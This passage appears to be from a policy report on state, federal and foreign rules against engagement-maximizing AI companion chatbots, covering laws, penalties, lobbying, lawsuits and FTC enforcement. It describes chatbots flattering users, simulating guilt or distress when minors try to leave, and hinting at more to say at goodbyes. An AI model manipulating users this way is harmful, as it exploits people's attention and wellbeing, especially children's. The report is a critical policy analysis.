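| California SB 1119 | Time limits, no push notifications, less flattery, no discouraging of breaks | Under-18s | Prosecutors, for up to $15,000 per child; harmed children, for their losses | July 2027 |
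| Washington HB 2225 | Eight manipulative techniques | Known minors, and users of products aimed at minors | The attorney general and injured users, under consumer protection law | January 2027 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Rewards meant to maximize time; some replies to goodbyes | Minors | Injured users, for their losses or $1,000 per violation | January 2027 |

Protzmann lists Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Georgia among the other states that restrict rewards or affirmations designed to maximize engagement. The Idaho, Iowa and Georgia laws take effect in July 2027, and Georgia can fine a firm up to $10,000 for each knowing violation. Connecticut's law resembles Washington's and takes effect in January 2027. Colorado's HB 1263 addresses rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals, which affect people much as slot machines do.

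The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) prohibits manipulative techniques and lists eight examples, including prompting a minor to return for companionship and simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to leave. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rated the law more prescriptive than Oregon's law or California's first one. Washington's list omits hinting that the chatbot has one more thing to tell, the technique that kept people talking longest in the experiments on goodbyes. A court could still treat the hint as manipulative, because the list is not exhaustive. But the law covers techniques that prolong "an emotional relationship", and a firm could argue that the hint only makes people curious.

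Oregon's law comes closest to describing engagement optimization. The Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* restricts rewards or affirmations given "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" a user spends. Proving a violation requires evidence of the firm's purpose, which a user can't see in the app. But a plaintiff who gets past the first stage of a lawsuit can demand internal documents, which might include the test results that led the firm to add the reward.

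None of these laws prohibits a firm from using return rates to choose between models. OpenAI could still release a version like HH to adults because more of them came back to use it. If HH flattered teenagers in California the way it flattered users in April 2025, OpenAI would probably break the rule on flattery, but its reason for choosing HH would not matter.

### Whether the penalties are large enough

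California's maximum penalty of $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation is far more than a firm earns from a child. If a violation brought in an extra $15 per child, a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the maximum would cancel the gain. Courts may impose much less, and the maximum for a negligent violation is $5,000. Even so, a firm would need to be very confident that it wouldn't be caught to risk a violation.

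Private lawsuits are a weaker threat, partly because teenagers who enjoy a chatbot's flattery are unlikely to sue over it. Under SB 1119, a child who suffers emotional harm can sue only if the harm amounts to serious emotional distress. Washington's consumer protection law lets private plaintiffs recover only for injury to their business or property, which would exclude many teenagers who were distressed but lost no money. Oregon relies entirely on private suits because its law doesn't provide for enforcement by the attorney general, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*.

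California also requires independent audits, which should raise the chance of catching a breach. Auditors may see all the documents they reasonably need, which firms must keep for as long as the chatbot is available and for five years after that. Each firm must publish a summary of its audit. But the first audits aren't due until January 2029, and firms with annual revenue below $500 million don't need one before 2032. Character.AI earned a small fraction of that at its peak. The delay therefore covers most of the companion apps that worry legislators, but not OpenAI, Google or Meta.

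The time limits are easier to check, but they only restrain firms when use is heavy. Character.AI's users averaged 75 minutes a day, so a teenager who matched that average would still be 45 minutes under the two-hour cap. A child can also spend two hours with one company's chatbots and then open another's.

Washington's limits apply only when a firm knows that a user is a minor or aims its product at minors, so a firm has some reason not to find out users' ages. California's SB 1119 removed this incentive by requiring a firm to determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that phone apps will mostly receive the user's age bracket from the operating system. For chatbots on the web, the state's proposed rules would accept methods such as facial analysis or government identification, but not a user's own statement of age.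 Eichen and Leong also expect SB 1119 to cover some general-purpose assistants, because it defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, not by how a firm markets it.

A firm that excludes minors escapes most of SB 1119. It must check ages and publicly explain how, but it can design its product for adults as it likes. Character.AI, which ended open-ended chat for under-18s in 2025, may have little to change. For other companion firms, excluding teenagers may well be cheaper than building a less engaging chatbot for them.

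SB 1119 also appears to leave a six-month gap. It removes SB 243's break reminder on 1 January 2027, but its own limits don't start until 1 July. Until then, minors in California could have neither unless firms act voluntarily.

### How bargaining changed the California bills

California nearly adopted a limit that would have covered all users, including adults. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. By September 2025, the bill no longer included that clause or independent audits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) says the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill.

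*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes how industry groups won concessions on SB 243. The technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying the state legislature in the first half of 2025. Several industry groups had opposed both SB 243 and a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. After winning the concessions, some of these groups began supporting SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064. Common Sense Media withdrew its support for SB 243, and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics warned that the bill could become "an empty gesture".

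The governor signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, so the industry got roughly what it wanted. But the lobbying figures cover many bills, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also opposed the engagement clause, arguing that it violated free speech. Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, told Lima-Strong that he would have liked the strongest possible protections but needed the legislature's votes and the governor's signature.

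Legislators returned to the subject within a year with SB 1119, which built on a ballot measure on children's chatbots that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had jointly proposed in early 2026. The two had dropped the measure after other advocates objected that the legislature should decide. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill as it stood on 1 July, ten weeks before it became law. That version provided for annual audits, punitive damages and access to audit data for academic researchers. The final law requires audits every two years and drops the other two provisions.

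Some changes made the bill stricter or clearer. The July version banned push notifications only at certain hours, while the final one turns them off by default. The July version also defined sycophancy as validating users for "the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The final text refers instead to flattery that is disproportionate to the context. A tester can apply that standard without knowing why the model flatters people, but the change removed the bill's clearest reference to engagement optimization.

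OpenAI supported SB 1119, which fits the argument that firms accept limits more readily when their rivals must obey them too. But OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid a much harsher law, having seen California come close to passing one. Minors probably bring in little of its revenue, so its support doesn't show that it would accept similar limits for adults.

### Other ways to write the rules

Australia lets industry associations draft codes, which its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, then registers and enforces. Companies that break a registered code can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. If a draft is too weak, the commissioner can reject it and write a binding standard herself. She rejected drafts from two parts of the industry in 2023 and then wrote standards for both. American self-regulatory bodies have rarely faced such a direct threat.

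Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compared the Australian code for chatbots with New York's law, California's SB 243 and OpenAI's own rules. They sorted the measures into three kinds. "Locks and blocks" keep out certain users or content, for example through age checks. Relational measures address users' unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Accountability measures make firms assess risks and answer to someone else for the results.

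Fraser and colleagues found Australia strong on age checks, content blocks and accountability, but thought its code needed more on harmful relationships. They called OpenAI's rules "world-leading" on relationship risks but "light on accountability and transparency". OpenAI had therefore written the most relevant standards of the four, but it alone decided whether it met them.

A government could combine these strengths by requiring a firm to publish standards for its chatbot's behaviour and let an outsider check them. SB 1119, which California passed after the comparison appeared, does part of this for minors. Each firm must publish a child safety policy, and auditors will examine whether the firm has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law.

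Fraser and colleagues want governments to go further and impose a general duty of care, because a list of known harms can't cover every way a firm might exploit someone's attachment. Such a duty could apply to a hint at the end of a chat or a decision to release a clingier model. But a firm would find it harder to know in advance what the duty required, and a regulator would probably need several court cases to establish its meaning.

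In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that target firms' goals more directly. The rules cover AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally, and would bar firms from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Firms would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use and let them leave companion services without obstruction. These provisions cover adults as well as children. A regulator would still have to establish what a firm's goal was, but one with broad powers to inspect companies could at least ask for the records.

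The European Union treats most chatbots as low-risk under its AI Act, so firms mainly have to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The European Commission has been preparing a separate Digital Fairness Act, and in 2025 it consulted the public on manipulative interfaces and addictive design. The European Parliament and member states would have to approve the Digital Fairness Act for it to become law.

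### Lawsuits against chatbot firms

Engle and colleagues reported that private plaintiffs had brought more than 25 cases over mental-health harms from chatbots by May 2026. Most rely on consumer protection law or on product liability, which makes a company pay for injuries caused by a defective product. The claims involve suicide, murder and other severe harm, and many are before state and federal courts in California.

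The best-known case against Character.AI began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company announced new safety features that week, including a notice after an hour of continuous use. It made its main product change 13 months later, without a verdict, when it ended open-ended chat for minors. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits involving minors' suicides after that, in January 2026, according to Skila AI (2026).

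Garcia's lawsuit was only one of the pressures on Character.AI to make the change. In the two months before the company announced it, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbot companies, California passed SB 243, and senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. But the first lawsuits came before all of these and drew much of the public attention that led to them.

OpenAI moved faster, launching parental controls in late September 2025 after Adam Raine's parents sued it in August. The controls let parents set hours when their child can't use ChatGPT. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI under consumer protection and privacy law in January 2026, after the company had removed teenagers from open-ended chat. The suit can't have caused that change, but it may make the company or its new owner more reluctant to reverse it.

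In each case, the firm changed how it treated minors or people in crisis. None of these suits is known to have led a firm to stop optimizing for engagement among adults. Product liability is poorly suited to that problem because a plaintiff has to show an injury. Few lawyers would take the case of someone who loses an hour's sleep every night to a companion chatbot, even though the harm is real.

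Liability also deters a firm only up to the value of what it owns, so a firm close to bankruptcy has little more to lose from a larger judgment. Character.AI's buyer bid a little over $32 million, which is less than the maximum California penalty for intentional violations affecting 2,200 children. Plaintiffs have responded by suing companies that supplied chatbot firms with money or computing power. Engle and colleagues mention two such cases, and in Garcia's case the court refused to dismiss the claims at an early stage. If that approach succeeds, companies like Google will have a reason to examine a chatbot's design before they support it.

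### What the social media trials add

The 2026 trials over social media addiction tested whether a company can be liable for how it designs its product, rather than for what its users post. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their apps had harmed her as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, which Meta earns in less than half an hour.

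The award was a larger threat to Meta because thousands of similar claims were pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount, the total would be $12 billion. The jury didn't order Meta to change Instagram, but five months after the verdict Meta agreed to its settlement with the states, which included the two-hour limit for teenagers. The states could demand changes because they were suing on behalf of the public and Meta wanted to end the litigation.

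That settlement came years after Meta's staff first proposed stronger break reminders, and some of the plaintiffs were adults by the time a jury heard their evidence. Chatbot cases may move faster, since lawyers can reuse arguments that have worked and already know which documents to request. But a chatbot can change several times a year, so a court may be judging a model the firm withdrew long ago.

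### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can still create a legal duty, because a firm must not mislead its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, presumes that an explicit claim matters to customers, and it doesn't have to prove that the firm intended to deceive anyone.

The FTC judges a statement by the overall impression it creates, so even a literally true statement can be deceptive. If OpenAI chose model versions by how often people returned, the FTC could argue that ordinary users took the company's pledge on time spent to cover return visits too, though a court might disagree.

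A firm that breaks a promise about engagement might face only a small penalty the first time the FTC catches it. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted a 20-year order governing its conduct. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

State attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, partly by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. Meta disputed the verdict. An attorney general could bring a similar case over a chatbot firm's false claim about engagement, but would first need evidence of how the firm chose its models.

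The FTC may already have some of that evidence. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Character.AI, to provide information about their chatbots. Its questions covered how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. Engle and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the study was still running, and inferred that enforcement was unlikely soon. They added that the agency's leaders had consistently said it would not be an AI regulator.

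The inquiry does not appear to have produced a public report or a case against any of the seven firms. A similar FTC study of social media and video companies began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot findings would appear in mid-2029 and describe products no longer in use. The orders may have made some firms more careful in the meantime, but outsiders can't tell.

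### Free speech, vague terms and federal law

The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and chatbot firms can argue that it covers what their models write. When EFF opposed the engagement clause in SB 243, it said courts would apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. The state would have to show a compelling reason for the restriction and draft it narrowly. EFF doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify a rule for all users, "especially adults". This helps explain why the surviving rules protect minors.

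Courts haven't settled how far the argument extends. In Garcia's case, the judge declined at an early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Engle and colleagues warn that rulings on social media laws "do not bode well" for chatbot laws. But those rulings have been mixed. Courts at first blocked California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court rejected most of the challenge, and the state is now writing rules under the law.

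The risk probably depends on what a law restricts. A ban on flattery is easier to challenge because it restricts the content of replies, while a time limit or a rule on notifications applies whatever the chatbot writes. A rule against using return rates to choose a model would restrict a business decision without limiting what the model can say. A firm could argue that choosing a model is like editing a newspaper, but that argument seems harder to make.

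Many of the laws also contain terms that people will interpret differently. The Reason Foundation objected to vague definitions in Washington's bill and asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features in its testimony, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warned businesses about "ambiguous and undefined terms" in Oregon's bill in *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026). For example, two reasonable people could disagree about whether a chatbot's praise for a teenager's poem is excessive, and a firm can't be sure what "reasonable measures" require.

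Anyone with a test account can check whether a chatbot follows California's one-hour session limit and ban on push notifications. But these rules treat a child revising for an exam the same as one confiding in a fictional boyfriend. Legislators could make the other rules less vague by attaching a test to them, such as the share of goodbyes that the chatbot answers with a plea to stay.

Congress could also override the state laws. The White House wants a single national framework for AI and has asked for legislation on harms to children, but in May 2026 Engle and colleagues saw no clear path through Congress. An executive order from December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though it said the proposed federal framework shouldn't displace state laws on child safety. State chatbot rules for minors may therefore be less likely to be overridden than any future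 rules for adults.

Protzmann describes two federal bills on minors' use of chatbots. The CHATBOT Act would give parents control over screen time, notifications and rewards, and the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. A national law would stop firms from designing one chatbot for California and another for Texas. But it could leave users worse off if Congress adopted weaker limits and prevented states from keeping stronger ones.

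### The White House deadlines

The federal government has meanwhile asked the largest companies for voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that, according to a White House statement on 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

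The accord covers the developers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and, because SpaceX owns xAI, Grok. It doesn't include Character.AI, Replika or MiniMax. The announced deadlines concern safety teams, auditors and internal controls, and do not appear to include any limit on engagement or any penalty for missing a date.

The auditors could still help check a promise about engagement. Much of the cost of an audit comes from finding qualified people, agreeing on confidentiality and giving them access to records. Once a firm has done that, it could ask the same auditor to check which metrics its managers saw before they released a model. The standards due in January could require this, but if they don't, an auditor could approve a firm's safety controls without asking how it chose the version that people use.
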